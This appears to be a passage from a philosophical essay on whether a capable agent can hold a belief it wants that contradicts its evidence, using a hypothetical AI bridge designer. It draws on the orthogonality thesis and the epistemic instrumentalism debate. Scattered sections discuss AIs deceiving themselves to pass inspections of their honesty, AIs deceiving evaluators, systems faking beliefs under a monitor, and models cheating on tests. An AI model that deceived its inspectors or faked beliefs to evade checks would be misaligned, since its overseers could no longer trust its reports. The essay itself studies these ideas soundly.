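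The recall result also falls short of what the designer would need, because the version with higher pay measured people's memory of the feedback, not their estimates of their own rank. The feedback was fairly weak evidence of rank. Someone who starts with no idea of their rank and hears that two of the three others did better should still think there is about a 26% chance of being in the top half. Participants could have recalled the feedback without having held a second, accurate belief about their rank all along.

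The experiment suggests that separation by time is roughly possible. Participants apparently held a flattering belief in ordinary circumstances while still having access to some of the evidence against it. But even in ordinary circumstances they were paid for accurate estimates, and that payment was not enough to undo the recovery in their confidence. A designer that worked like this would use the accurate record for its largest contracts and perhaps not for the small ones. The money also came with a question about the feedback, so participants knew which evidence to consider, while a designer choosing a joint may have no such prompt.

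### Separation by component

The designer might instead divide itself into parts, so that one part knows the truth and another doesn't. Philosophers have proposed similar divisions to explain how people deceive themselves. Davidson proposed a boundary between a person's attitudes. Others go further and divide the person into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as relatively independent agents with their own beliefs and intentions.

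People who debate the orthogonality thesis have imagined a machine with one part that models the world and another that searches for plans. The machine's goal is paperclips, which are all to its left, so a planner with an accurate picture would turn left. But the sights on the right serve the world model better, so it shows the planner a horde of imaginary zombies on the left while keeping an accurate record that there are none.

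One objection is that the machine wastes computation on imagining zombies. It also needs more machinery than it first appears to. To give the planner useful false beliefs, the world model must also contain an accurate model of the world, and must choose between false pictures by predicting what the planner would do with each. This makes the world model a small agent with its own planner. Another objection is that the story treats parts of a machine as if they were people with conflicting wishes. A large neural network may not even have separate parts for modelling the world and for pursuing goals.

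Suppose the designer were built this way anyway. Its world model records that the footbridge fell but sends the planner a false report that the bridge is in perfect condition. The planner will then choose the cheap joint unless it also receives another false report, such as that the cheap joint is out of stock. If the world model tests 20 such reports on a copy of the planner before each decision, the machine plans 21 times, while a machine that gave its planner accurate information would plan once.

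This waste doesn't make the machine impossible, and with enough computing power it might design excellent bridges. The harder problem is that only the planner holds the false belief. The planner's belief is real, since it acts on everything it sees. But the machine's skill depends on the world model, which doesn't share that belief and in effect chooses the joints, so the machine as a whole behaves as if the footbridge fell. If the goal was for the whole machine to believe the footbridge didn't fall, this design doesn't achieve it.

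Reversing the roles doesn't help. If the planner has the accurate model and some other part holds the comforting belief, that belief doesn't guide anything, and the designer is pretending again.

### Delegation to an outside system

The designer could leave its own mind undivided and get help from a separate system. Some people argue that an agent with goals about its own mind can't have as wide a range of goals as the orthogonality thesis suggests. One response is that such an agent could build a separate optimiser, a system designed purely to achieve goals well, and have it serve the agent's interests. People might similarly want machines to do the most difficult planning for them, without turning themselves into better planners.

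The two systems would still refer to each other, because the optimiser's goals would depend on what the designer wants for its own mind. This dependence may complicate the optimiser's goals, but it is hard to see why it would limit the optimiser's intelligence. The optimiser can believe the photographs because its goal concerns the designer's beliefs, not the optimiser's own.

The designer would have a false belief on every account above. It would assert that the footbridge was standing and act on that belief whenever it acted for itself. The optimiser would use its information about the collapse to design the new bridges with heavy joints.

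The designer has to be careful about what it learns from the optimiser. Suppose it knows that the optimiser is right 99% of the time, and asks it whether the footbridge is standing. If the optimiser answers "no", the designer should lower its credence that the bridge is standing from 0.99 to 0.5. The designer can avoid this by instructing the optimiser never to mention the footbridge, whatever happens to it. It can give this instruction without knowing whether the bridge fell, and the optimiser's silence is then no evidence either way.

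The designer might still infer from the new bridges that the footbridge had fallen. If the optimiser would use a heavy joint 90% of the time when the footbridge had fallen and 30% of the time when it was standing, one heavy joint should lower the designer's credence that it was standing to 0.97. Five would lower it to about 0.29, if each counted as independent evidence. To keep the false belief, the designer would have to stop looking at the plans or never ask itself why they all used the same joint.

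A designer that relies on an optimiser could still count as capable, just as we usually accept that a director who relies on accountants can be good at running a company. Some would disagree, saying that the designer is too ignorant of its own projects and that only the optimiser is capable. But Legg and Hutter's measure applies to any rule for choosing actions, so it can score the two together. Without the optimiser, the designer would be as bad at designing bridges as its false belief made it.

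Separation by subject therefore gives the clearest case of a single agent that is both mistaken and capable, as long as little of its work depends on the mistake. Separation by time allows a more important mistake, but the agent can't be comfortable and fully competent at once. Delegation lets the agent be both, if we count the help it has arranged as part of what it can do.

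## Whether such an agent could arise and stay capable

An agent that is both capable and mistaken today may not be able to stay that way. The bridge designer, for example, might soon lose its false belief or its skill. It might also never arise, because the process that makes it good at designing bridges could remove its odd goal.

### Exceptions to the thesis

Bostrom allows that some combinations of goal and intelligence may not last. He writes that a mind that can modify itself and has "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not remain intelligent for long. He adds that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations. The designer's goal requires a fairly sophisticated mind, since the designer has to represent its own beliefs as well as its bridges.

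Armstrong goes further in *General purpose intelligence* and says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his examples uses Kurt Gödel's result that, roughly, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the statement of this kind that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove. Whenever the agent becomes more intelligent, it has a new statement to prove, so it never reaches its goal.

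Armstrong's other examples are closer to the designer. One agent wants to be much less efficient, and another wants to impress people who wish it were much less efficient. He accepts that such an agent could start out at any level of intelligence, but he thinks it would not stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it became intelligent at all. His thesis therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own level of intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need perhaps twenty years to check what they were. This narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't try to show that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

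Arbital's entry makes an exception for goals that demand particular ways of thinking. It also measures a goal's difficulty only by how hard it would be to find external actions that achieve it. The designer's goal is about its own mind, so this version of the thesis doesn't cover it.

### Wanting one falsehood and wanting to be stupid

Arbital's exception plausibly covers the designer. Bostrom's and Armstrong's examples fit it less well because they concern intelligence as a whole. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 kinds of task, and the fate of the footbridge is relevant to 20 of them. An agent that wants to be less intelligent would like to do worse at all 1,000. The designer has no objection to improving at the other 980, and has a reason to improve at them if it wants good bridges.

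Better reasoning in one subject carries over to others, though. A more intelligent designer might notice that nobody has asked it to repaint the footbridge in years and work out why. Its goal therefore seems to give it a reason to stay slightly worse at reasoning, which would be a mild form of the desire to be stupid.

Whether the designer acts on this reason depends on what it already believes. If it has seen the ruins and is still planning to deceive itself, it can foresee the danger. If it has a credence of 0.99 that the footbridge is standing, it expects better reasoning to confirm this. Under the square-root measure of comfort used earlier, it expects to lose only about 0.005 even from an upgrade that would settle the question, so it would accept the upgrade if its next bridge would be better by 0.01. If the footbridge has in fact fallen, the designer will then lose its belief and keep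 its new intelligence, the opposite of what happens to Bostrom's mind.

The designer would still want the belief, however, and would know how it had lost it. It could reacquire the belief and refuse all further upgrades, or give up whatever kind of reasoning had exposed the truth. After several rounds of this, it might be about as limited as a mind that had wanted to be stupid from the start. A designer that cared a lot about its other bridges would probably stop well before becoming that limited.

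The wording of a goal does not reliably show whether it undermines intelligence. "I want to believe that my designs never fail" does not mention intelligence, but an agent can hold this belief only if it fails to notice its mistakes. Similarly, Armstrong's agent that wants to impress people who prefer it inefficient has a goal that mentions only other people's opinions. An exception for goals that undermine intelligence should cover any goal that has that effect, which includes the goal of holding some beliefs but not others.

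### What someone who denies the thesis has to claim

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G must accept a series of claims:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society would also fail, even with a strong motive, a million years and great knowledge of AI.
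4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.
5. No alien society could either.
6. No course of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, would produce an efficient agent with goal G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

He considers all of these claims extraordinarily strong. The later ones follow from the claim that no such algorithm can exist, so a counterexample to any of them would refute that claim.

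Suppose G is to believe that one particular footbridge succeeded. Given a million years, engineers could very probably build an efficient agent with this goal. They could try a machine that judges every bridge strictly except its first, and they would have time to correct its faults. It is also easy to imagine a country that runs excellent railways even though its people wrongly believe that their ancestors won a certain battle and want to go on believing it. The claim about reinforcement learning is less clearly true. Slocum and colleagues trained false beliefs into language models by another method, but they did not try to make the models want those beliefs.

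The claim about a being with unlimited intelligence needs a change before it can apply to the designer. Armstrong supports it by imagining a super-agent that designs a smaller agent to carry out its goals in the real world. This works if the super-agent wants paperclips, because it doesn't matter who makes them. But a super-agent that wants to believe in the footbridge gains nothing by building a machine that also wants to believe in it. It would be better off building a machine that hid the photographs. If it never built a second bridge designer, that would show only that it had no reason to. Armstrong suggests elsewhere that a threat or a large reward could provide a reason to build an agent with any goal, and that would work here too.

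Now suppose G is the goal of being wrong about as many things as possible. Every true belief that helps with a task counts against this goal, and an agent needs many true beliefs to succeed across a wide range of tasks. Engineers quite plausibly could not combine this goal with that range of abilities in a million years. A society that managed to be wrong about nearly everything would have trouble growing food, so it would not stay rich enough to count. Someone who denies the thesis can therefore accept the whole list fairly comfortably for this goal. A wish to believe that one's designs never fail falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how much of the agent's work relies on the belief.

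Armstrong describes two ways the thesis might be false of the machines people build. One is incompleteness, where no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals. The other is convergence, where all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Broad wishes to be mistaken are a plausible example of the goals that incompleteness would rule out. They don't support convergence, because an agent that can't want to be wrong about everything could still want paperclips, sand or a flattering belief about one bridge.

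### Agents that model themselves

Some critics argue that Armstrong's exception should cover goals about any part of an agent's thinking machinery, not only its level of intelligence. A powerful agent that acts on the physical world is an important part of that world, so its model of the world has to include itself. Its goals for the world are then partly goals about its own machinery. On their view, the thesis applies fully only to agents with closed-off tasks such as chess, and every agent powerful enough to reshape the world is an exception.

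The critics also describe how such an agent might break. One process in it updates the model to match the world, while another searches for actions that will make the world match the goal. If the search is much more sophisticated than the model, it may arrive at corrupting the model, so that the goal appears to be met, as the easiest way to succeed. The critics conclude that the agent's makers have to include protecting the model among its goals. If they are right, every powerful agent must value an accurate model and so can't value a distorted one.

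Defenders of the thesis reply that an agent can want an accurate model as a means to its other goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips has to understand wire, factories and whatever affects them, so it has a reason to keep its model accurate even if it doesn't value accuracy for its own sake. It must start with a fairly good model to see that learning would help, but its makers can supply one.

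They also reply that an agent judges plans by its current model. Suppose one plan would make 1,000 paperclips, and another would make none but would edit the agent's model to show a million. Its current model predicts no paperclips from the second plan, so an agent that wants real paperclips will reject it. An agent that only wanted its model to show a high count would choose the edit, but it would be getting what it wanted.

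These replies seem right about paperclips, and they show that an agent can model itself without any special restriction on its goals. But, like Hibbard's proposal, they don't protect the designer's model, which correctly predicts that the edit will work. They suggest instead that the designer would edit itself carefully. Suppose it has a credence of 0.01 that the footbridge is standing, expects to build ten more bridges, and values the false belief at 2 in total. As before, the cheap joint is worth 1 if the footbridge is standing and 0 if it fell, while the heavy joint is worth 0.6 either way. Editing the credence to 0.99 would make the designer switch to the cheap joint. By its current credence, it would expect to lose 0.59 per bridge, or 5.9 in total, which is more than the 2 it would gain, so it would refuse the edit. If it could also give itself a rule to use only heavy joints, it would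 avoid that loss and still gain the 2.

The designer may not keep the rule after the edit. Once it believes in the footbridge, it thinks the cheap joint is worth 0.99, so the rule seems to waste 0.39 on every bridge. The designer will drop the rule unless it has made this impossible or given itself some other reason to obey, such as a false belief that cheap joints are illegal. It can use its undistorted model to plan the safest way to distort that model, but only once, and afterwards it is left with a plan whose purpose it no longer understands.

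If the designer can modify its goals as well as its beliefs, it has the reason Häggström suggested in his reply for keeping its wish, which is that it would be less likely to hold the belief without it. This reason is strong while the designer knows that the footbridge fell. It becomes weak once the designer has deceived itself, because it then expects that an ordinary engineer who followed the evidence would probably believe in the footbridge too. Bostrom notes that an agent may discard some of its goals if storing them takes more resources than they are likely to be worth. A designer that is confident in its footbridge might delete the wish for this reason, and then believe the next photograph it sees. Bostrom also mentions agents with final goals about their own goals. A designer that wanted to be the kind of agent that trusts its first work would have a further reason to keep the wish.

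### How training could produce the goal

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a general principle for predicting what AIs will want. Training should leave them with motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. On this principle, the designer's wish to believe in the footbridge can survive if it doesn't affect the designer's work in training. If it makes that work even slightly worse, selection may remove it. Suppose selection takes place in rounds, and designers with the wish are 1% less likely to get through each one. After 500 rounds, they will be about 150 times rarer, relative to the others, than at the start.

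If no task in training depends on the footbridge, training would neither discourage nor encourage the wish, so it would have to arise by accident. Trainers might encourage it unintentionally by giving higher marks to a designer that spoke proudly of its early work. However, they would be rewarding what the designer said, and a designer that knew the truth could earn the same marks by lying.

Armstrong describes a more deliberate method. He points out that people with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gun doesn't change their intelligence. He proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one AI, where a simple monitor checks whether some measurable goal is being met and punishes the rest of the system if it isn't. He expects that if the threatened part is anything like a human, it will soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with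 their captors, and the monitor can then be removed. To produce the bridge designer, the monitor would have to read the system's credence in the footbridge and punish the system whenever that credence fell below, say, 0.9. If the monitor could only read the system's statements, it would encourage the system to fake the belief. Armstrong's last step, from avoiding punishment to wanting the belief for its own sake, relies on a comparison with people that may not hold for machines.

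People who inspect an AI's beliefs for safety might accidentally create a similar pressure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks considers a test in which inspectors look inside an AI to check whether it honestly reports its beliefs. He draws on the biologist Robert Trivers, who argues that people evolved to hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others. Selection could similarly favour AIs that seem more benevolent than they are "while believing their own illusion". An AI that sincerely thought a dangerous plan was safe would pass the test and could then carry it out.

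Hendrycks's evidence about people includes a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. If they were typical of their fields, at least 44% were wrong, but the figure doesn't show that the error evolved to deceive anyone. His argument about AI also treats self-deception as a means, since the false belief helps the AI only by misleading its inspectors. That advantage would disappear if the inspectors checked the results of the AI's plans instead. The AI would not have to want the belief, because selection could leave it with a bias.

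A useful bias could still turn into something the agent values. Hendrycks mentions that evolution left people with a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which now makes them prone to obesity. People want sweet food whether or not it helps them survive, and an AI might come to want a comforting belief in the same way. But he also argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that value anything above their own spread will lose out to those that don't. On that view, competition could preserve self-deception while it was useful but remove a final goal of believing in a footbridge.

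*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a formal model with a related result about deceiving others. In the model, an AI's real capability and its deception of evaluators both raise its chance of having successors, so selection increases both. The model assumes that the two are independent, so a deceptive AI is no worse than an honest one at designing a capable successor. This assumption is reasonable for an AI that knows the truth and lies to its evaluators, but doubtful for one that deceives itself, because it might copy a fault it can't see into its successor.

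### Whether competition removes strange goals

The 2026 post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues more generally that selection shapes an agent's beliefs and goals together. An agent can have only the goals that its model of the world can represent, so a worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want a job. The post concludes that evolution or training will produce a narrower range of agents than the orthogonality thesis suggests. This argument might seem to help the designer, since it allows beliefs to develop because they serve a goal.

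One commenter on the post doubts that language models would need such beliefs. A model that has learned to cheat on its tests might speak as a security consultant or as a malicious hacker, whichever was convenient at the time, without settling on either. The commenter suggests that convenient beliefs in people may be a workaround for the limits of an evolved brain. If so, human self-deception is weak evidence about what training will produce in machines.

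Another post from 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that an extremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce one. Agents whose goals lead them to improve their intelligence and their models of the world should do better than others. A paperclip maximiser also has the extra work of keeping a usable idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and of resisting changes that would make it more adaptable.

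The bridge designer would have a harder task than the paperclip maximiser, because it has to keep its idea of a footbridge through the same changes and also protect a mistake from everything it learns. But a better model of the world does not help equally in every competition. A commenter on the post points out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, and that small agents that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might beat very clever ones. A designer that competed only for bridge contracts could keep a mistaken belief without losing work, as long as the belief never affected its bids.

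Critics of the post reply that the thesis concerns which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which minds competition favours, and that everyone agrees competition makes some goals more likely than others. One of these critics is still unsure about an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal is short, but it seems harder to achieve than its length suggests. Since 4 = 2 × 2, the agent would have to misunderstand either multiplication or what a prime is, whereas the designer has to misunderstand only one bridge.

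Competition also matters less if one agent has already won. The post accepts that a system with a foolish goal might defeat all its rivals before the goal held it back, but argues that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it could not fully foresee. That is a good reason to expect the winner to keep learning about threats, but it gives the winner much less reason to find out whether a footbridge fell long ago, unless something it still relies on has the same weakness.

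## Whether epistemic norms depend on an agent's goals

Suppose the bridge designer has photographs of the ruins but still believes that its footbridge is standing, and this belief doesn't harm its other work. Most people would say that the designer ought to believe the photographs. Philosophers disagree about what could make this true when believing them would deprive the designer of something it wants and gain it nothing.

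### Evidence as a means to an end

Epistemic instrumentalists hold that epistemic norms give an agent reasons only because following them serves the agent's goals. A traveller who wants to catch a train has a reason to believe the timetable, much as she has a reason to buy a ticket. Intrinsicalists think evidence for a claim is a reason to believe it, whatever the believer wants.

Steglich-Petersen, in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, explains why instrumentalism appeals to naturalists, who want a view of the world that fits with science. Whether one thing is a means to another is an ordinary factual question, but it is hard to see how science could study a free-standing fact that people ought to believe what their evidence supports. Instrumentalism also promises a simpler theory, because reasons for belief would be one kind of practical reason. And if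 epistemic norms had no connection with anything else we care about, it would be puzzling why we should care about following them.

Another argument for instrumentalism is that the alternative requires a coincidence. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, points out that following the evidence is plainly useful most of the time, which is enough to explain why people developed epistemic norms and why they respect those who follow them. Intrinsicalists have to add that following the evidence is also valuable apart from its usefulness. People would then have learned to value it because it is useful, and it would just happen to have this other value too, which Willoughby finds suspiciously convenient.

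An intrinsicalist could reply that both kinds of value come from truth. Following the evidence is useful because it tends to lead to the truth, just as a good thermometer is useful because it is accurate, and intrinsicalists usually think that truth is the standard for belief. But this reply doesn't explain why an agent with no use for the truth should have a reason to believe it.

One can be an instrumentalist about the content of epistemic norms without being one about their authority. An instrumentalist about content thinks that the norms are rules for getting true beliefs and avoiding false ones. An instrumentalist about authority thinks that agents have reason to follow the norms only if doing so serves their goals. Someone could accept the first view and still think that everyone must follow the norms, whatever their goals. The bridge designer is a problem only for instrumentalists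 about authority. Everyone can agree that it has not followed the norms, but it is less clear that it has any reason to follow them.

### The film-goer who hears the ending

Thomas Kelly's 2003 objection to instrumentalism includes a case close to the designer's. Someone is about to watch a suspense thriller when a person nearby gives away the ending. As Steglich-Petersen recounts it, the film-goer would rather have no belief about how the film ends, but now seems to have good reason to form one. Kelly also says that he doesn't care at all whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. If he came across strong evidence that Russell was, he would still have strong reasons to believe it, the same reasons he would have had if he had gone looking for the answer. Philosophers call this the "too few reasons" objection, because people seem to have more reasons for belief than their goals can explain.

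Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Every agent has reason to believe what its evidence supports.
2. This reason is instrumental.
3. No instrumental reason applies to every agent.

Intrinsicalists reject the second claim. Most instrumentalists have rejected the third and tried to show that following the evidence always serves some goal.

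This is easier to show for an indifferent agent than for one that wants to avoid the truth. Suppose that having a true belief about the footbridge would bring a small benefit worth 0.01. An agent that didn't care about the footbridge would lose nothing by having the true belief, so it should accept the benefit. The designer values its false belief at 2, so it would lose 1.99 overall. The small benefit might still count as a reason, which is all the first claim requires. But on Kelly's view, clear photographs give the designer a strong reason, just as they would an engineer who wanted to know, and the two reasons are equally strong.

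The film-goer is in between. He wants to avoid a belief for a couple of hours and would be content to have no opinion in the meantime, whereas the designer wants to hold the opposite belief and keep it.

An instrumentalist can often find a goal that the original story left out. Willoughby discusses a version in which Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series, and a colleague shouts that a certain character died. If Max is like most people, he won't want to seem strange or offend his colleague by refusing to believe him. But philosophers can remove these goals from the story. "Idealized Max" wants only to believe that the character survived. The hardest test for an instrumentalist is a designer idealized in the same way, which would no longer care about clients or other bridges and would want only to believe that its footbridge is standing.

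### Looking for a goal that truth always serves

Perhaps every agent wants true beliefs. Richard Foley suggested that people are curious by nature, and Ernest Sosa suggested that we would prefer any one of our beliefs to be true, other things being equal. If the designer had this preference, it would have a reason to believe the photographs even though its other wish was stronger.

Sharadin objects that every agent would need to have this preference at all times and about every subject, and Kelly reports that he lacks it about whether Russell was left-handed. Insisting that Kelly must have it, because otherwise he would have no reason to believe his evidence, would assume what the instrumentalist is trying to explain. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, adds that people vary too much for any such goal to be universal. Some people don't even want to go on living.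 The single-minded designer also lacks the preference, by definition.

Hilary Kornblith argues that whatever people want, they need true beliefs to work out which actions will get it for them, so his argument doesn't require them to share a goal. Someone choosing between two toasters has to know what each one does, what they themselves value, and how to do the arithmetic. A false belief about any of these could lead them to choose the wrong toaster.

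Kornblith's argument applies to many of the single-minded designer's beliefs. The designer has to keep existing to keep believing in its footbridge, so it needs to know whether its power supply is reliable. If it plans to erase some memories, it needs to know which method works. It therefore has reason to follow the evidence about almost everything that could affect its belief. The exception is the footbridge itself. Once the designer has deceived itself, learning that the bridge fell would undo the belief it wants, so its goal gives it a reason to stay wrong about the bridge.

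Mark Schroeder tries to close this gap by pointing out that beliefs are connected. Suppose Mary wants new shoes. A mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead her to a chain of other mistakes, until she had trouble buying shoes. There is always some chance of this, so Mary always has some reason to believe the truth. In the same way, the designer's false belief might lead it to misjudge its power supply.

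But a small chance of a benefit is very easy to find. The designer's false belief might also impress an investor who pays for a second power supply, and by the same reasoning that possibility would give the designer a reason to keep the belief. Willoughby argues that if reasons are this easy to come by, there are reasons of this kind for nearly everything, including ignoring one's evidence. Instrumentalists would then have to explain why people notice the ones that favor following the evidence and overlook all the others. Any such explanation would account for people's judgments about the film-goer by itself, so these reasons would add nothing to it.

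### Following the evidence as a policy

Perhaps a general policy of following the evidence serves an agent's goals. Adam Leite described a defence of this kind, though he is not an instrumentalist, and Kornblith holds a similar view. A person who ignores evidence whenever it is unwelcome may find it hard to stop when something important depends on it. On this view Max should believe his colleague because doing so keeps up a good habit.

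The designer could follow the evidence about everything except its footbridge. This policy serves its goals better than one without exceptions, unless making one exception would lead it to make others. In that case, it has a reason to always follow the evidence. Whether one exception leads to others depends on how the designer's mind works, so this reason doesn't apply to every agent.

Willoughby compares this defence with rule consequentialism, the theory that people should follow the rules that would have the best results. If the designer gains something from following the policy in this case, an instrumentalist could have pointed to that gain without mentioning a policy. If it gains nothing, anyone who tells it to follow the policy anyway is no longer appealing to its goals. He also imagines aliens whose only goal is to violate epistemic norms, both in each case and as a general rule,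 so the policy would be of no use to them.

Michelle Dyke instead locates the relevant goals in the community. On her view, individual members have epistemic reasons because of what the group is trying to do. Engineers as a group want to find out which bridges fall, which would give the designer a reason even if it cared only about its footbridge. Willoughby replies that membership alone doesn't seem to create reasons, since belonging to a community with sexist aims doesn't give someone a reason to promote them. An engineers' association may well want accurate reports of every collapse, but an instrumentalist still has to explain why that matters to a designer that doesn't share its aims.

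### Many ends, and no guarantee

Willoughby thinks instrumentalists should stop looking for one goal that truth serves in every case. Following the evidence helps people find food and plan for the future, keeps them in practice, and earns the trust of colleagues who rely on what they say. Because it serves so many ends, people still have reason to do it when their particular wishes change.

Willoughby compares this to health. Few people want to be healthy purely for its own sake, but health helps with a career, a marriage and almost any sport. He calls it an "embedded" goal, one that a person has because it promotes so many of their other goals, whether or not they have thought about it. A child who wants to win at chess has the embedded goal of controlling the centre of the board, even if nobody has explained this to her. Embedded goals are stable, but they can lose their value. Health may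 have no value for someone in constant agony whose only wish is to end the pain as quickly as possible.

Most capable agents would have an embedded goal of following the evidence, including the ordinary bridge designer, which wants good bridges as well as its one comforting belief. But that goal need not give the designer a reason to follow the evidence in every case. Someone with good reason to look after their health may have no reason to refuse a single slice of cake, if it really will make no difference. The false belief about the footbridge might be similarly harmless, though earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that such beliefs usually stay so limited.

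Willoughby accepts that Idealized Max has no epistemic reason to believe that the character died. Max is neither epistemically rational nor irrational, though it is practically rational for him to believe what he wants to. According to Willoughby, philosophers tend to think otherwise because following the evidence is useful so often that people adopt a rule of thumb that it is always required, just as they tell children to eat vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy". The rule goes wrong only in cases so strange that the mistake does almost no harm.

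Sharadin reaches a similar position by rejecting the claim that every agent has reason to follow the evidence. He imagines someone who would only be devastated to learn that a friend had betrayed her, and who would lose nothing by continuing to think the friend loyal. He thinks instrumentalists should deny that she has a reason to believe her friend betrayed her, and then explain why people think and act as if everyone had reason to follow the evidence. Kornblith's argument doesn't show that everyone has this reason, but it can help explain why people assume so. True beliefs are useful to nearly everyone nearly all the time, so people have little occasion to notice the exceptions.

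### Whether evidence only gives permission

Steglich-Petersen questions an assumption behind Kelly's cases, that good evidence for a claim always gives people a reason to believe it. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Whiting, someone with evidence that the cakes are burning also has evidence that the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and evidence for endlessly many other claims like it. Nobody ought to form all these beliefs. Whiting proposes a weaker norm, that a person *may* believe a claim if and only if they have adequate evidence for it.

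This accounts for indifference. Kelly is permitted to believe that Russell was left-handed, but he does nothing wrong if he never thinks about it. The film-goer, too, could try to keep an open mind until the film is over. But the designer lacks adequate evidence that its footbridge is standing, so the norm does not permit it to believe that. The designer could comply by having no opinion, but then it would not have the belief it wants.

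The instrumentalist therefore has to explain why a prohibition has authority. Steglich-Petersen proposes modelling the prohibition on a norm of instrumental rationality that forbids having an aim while failing to take the means to it. Someone who aims at the truth about the footbridge but ignores the photographs breaks this norm, and could comply with it either by looking at them or by giving up the aim. The designer doesn't have that aim, so it is hard to see how such a norm would condemn the designer, unless anyone who forms a belief is already aiming at the truth.

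Steglich-Petersen also allows that evidence sometimes gives a person a reason to believe something, rather than only permitting the belief. He might have good reason to find out whether a lawn-repair chemical harms the environment before he sprays it, whatever he wants, and he would then have reason to believe what the evidence supports. Similarly, if walkers still set out for the footbridge after dark, the designer ought to find out whether it is there, even if the designer doesn't care about walkers.

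This is the first reply that applies to the single-minded designer, but it relies on a practical reason that doesn't depend on the designer's goals. Steglich-Petersen accepts that his view may disappoint naturalists for that reason. The reply also depends on walkers using the footbridge. If the bridge were in a valley that nobody visits any more, the designer might have no practical reason to want the truth.

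### Why a universal reply is unlikely

Willoughby conjectures that nobody will show that following the evidence always serves an agent's goals. Usefulness depends on circumstances, and almost every tool or set of rules is sometimes useless, as a knife is for leading a meditation. Any extra reasons instrumentalists find to follow the evidence would have to be present in every possible case, yet still come from the agent's goals. They also couldn't be so common that people had equally good reasons to do all sorts of other things, or they wouldn't explain what is special about evidence.

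This argument rests on past failures and on what tools are generally like, so it doesn't rule out that someone will find such reasons. The single-minded designer makes that harder to imagine, because its goal is to believe what its evidence counts against. Willoughby adds that the main support for the universal claim comes from philosophers' judgments about bizarre cases, and he doubts that such judgments are reliable enough. He also suggests testing experimentally how widely people share them.

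### What people say about the indifferent agent

In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz presented cases like Kelly's to people they recruited online in the United States, 189 in one study and 301 in another. Each participant read one of three stories about a woman who learns something she has no interest in. In the first, a reliable friend excitedly tells Nancy that the state beverage of Delaware is milk. In the second, Francine walks past a sign naming the family that gave a tree to the city. In the third, Romy overhears a stranger announce the 323rd entry in the phone book of Wichita, Kansas.

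Participants first answered true-or-false questions about the story. In both studies, about 58% rejected at least one of the features that Kelly builds into such cases. More than a third thought the woman would prefer a true belief on the subject to a false one. Thirteen percent in the first study and 20% in the second thought a true belief would serve her other goals. About a quarter didn't think she had reliable information.

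Müller and Díaz then looked at the participants who accepted that the woman had reliable information, no interest in the subject and no preference for the truth about it. They kept those who thought a true belief would serve her other goals, since many instrumentalists think so too. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, average agreement that she ought to believe the claim was about 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second. Most people therefore seem to share Kelly's verdict once they accept the case as he describes it.

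Participants also rated statements based on different explanations of the verdict. In both studies, the more strongly people agreed that the woman ought to believe the claim, the more strongly they tended to agree that she should prefer to believe in line with the available information, whether or not she already had that preference. When Müller and Díaz considered all the explanations together, only this one predicted the verdict in both studies. They take this result to support instrumentalists such as Steglich-Petersen, who appeal to the aims people should have.

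An intrinsicalist could agree with that statement too, by holding that she should have the preference simply because people ought to believe their evidence. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with a statement of the intrinsicalist view itself. They did in the first study, where the intrinsicalist statement averaged 4.39 and the other 4.99. But in the second study, which reworded both statements, the intrinsicalist one averaged slightly higher (4.82 against 4.70), so the results don't clearly favour either side.

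The stories also leave out the harder case of an agent who wants to avoid the truth. Nancy doesn't want to believe that the state beverage is lemonade. Müller and Díaz note that people might judge agents who do want to avoid the truth differently. Many participants couldn't accept that Nancy had no preference for a true belief, and they might find the designer even harder to imagine. This gives some support to Willoughby's claim that successful cases of this kind are very unusual.

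### Whether belief by its nature answers to truth

Intrinsicalists often try to explain the authority of epistemic norms by what a belief is. Someone who believes that a fallen bridge is standing has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Constitutivists about belief think this difference is part of what makes a state a belief. On their view, truth is the constitutive aim of belief, so a state without that aim wouldn't be a belief. If they are right, the designer can't escape the standard of truth by having unusual goals, because it wants a belief and any belief would come with that standard. Some philosophers make a parallel claim about action.

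How much this rules out depends on what having the aim involves. If a state must respond to evidence to be a belief, a designer that permanently fixed its credence at 0.99 might end up with a state that was not a belief, in which case it would not have the belief it wanted. If a belief only has to be the kind of state that normally responds to evidence, the fixed credence could be a defective belief, just as a heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart. The second view fits human self-deception better, because people who ignore evidence that they are ill do seem to believe they are well.

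Steglich-Petersen reports an objection from Charles Côté-Bouchard that a belief can have an aim only once it exists. If so, the aim can't give the film-goer a reason to form a belief about the ending, because he doesn't have one yet. The objection is weaker in the designer's case, because the designer already believes that its footbridge is standing. That belief is false, so if it aims at truth, it already fails to achieve its aim. For a constitutivist, then, an agent with a false belief may be an easier case than one with no belief.

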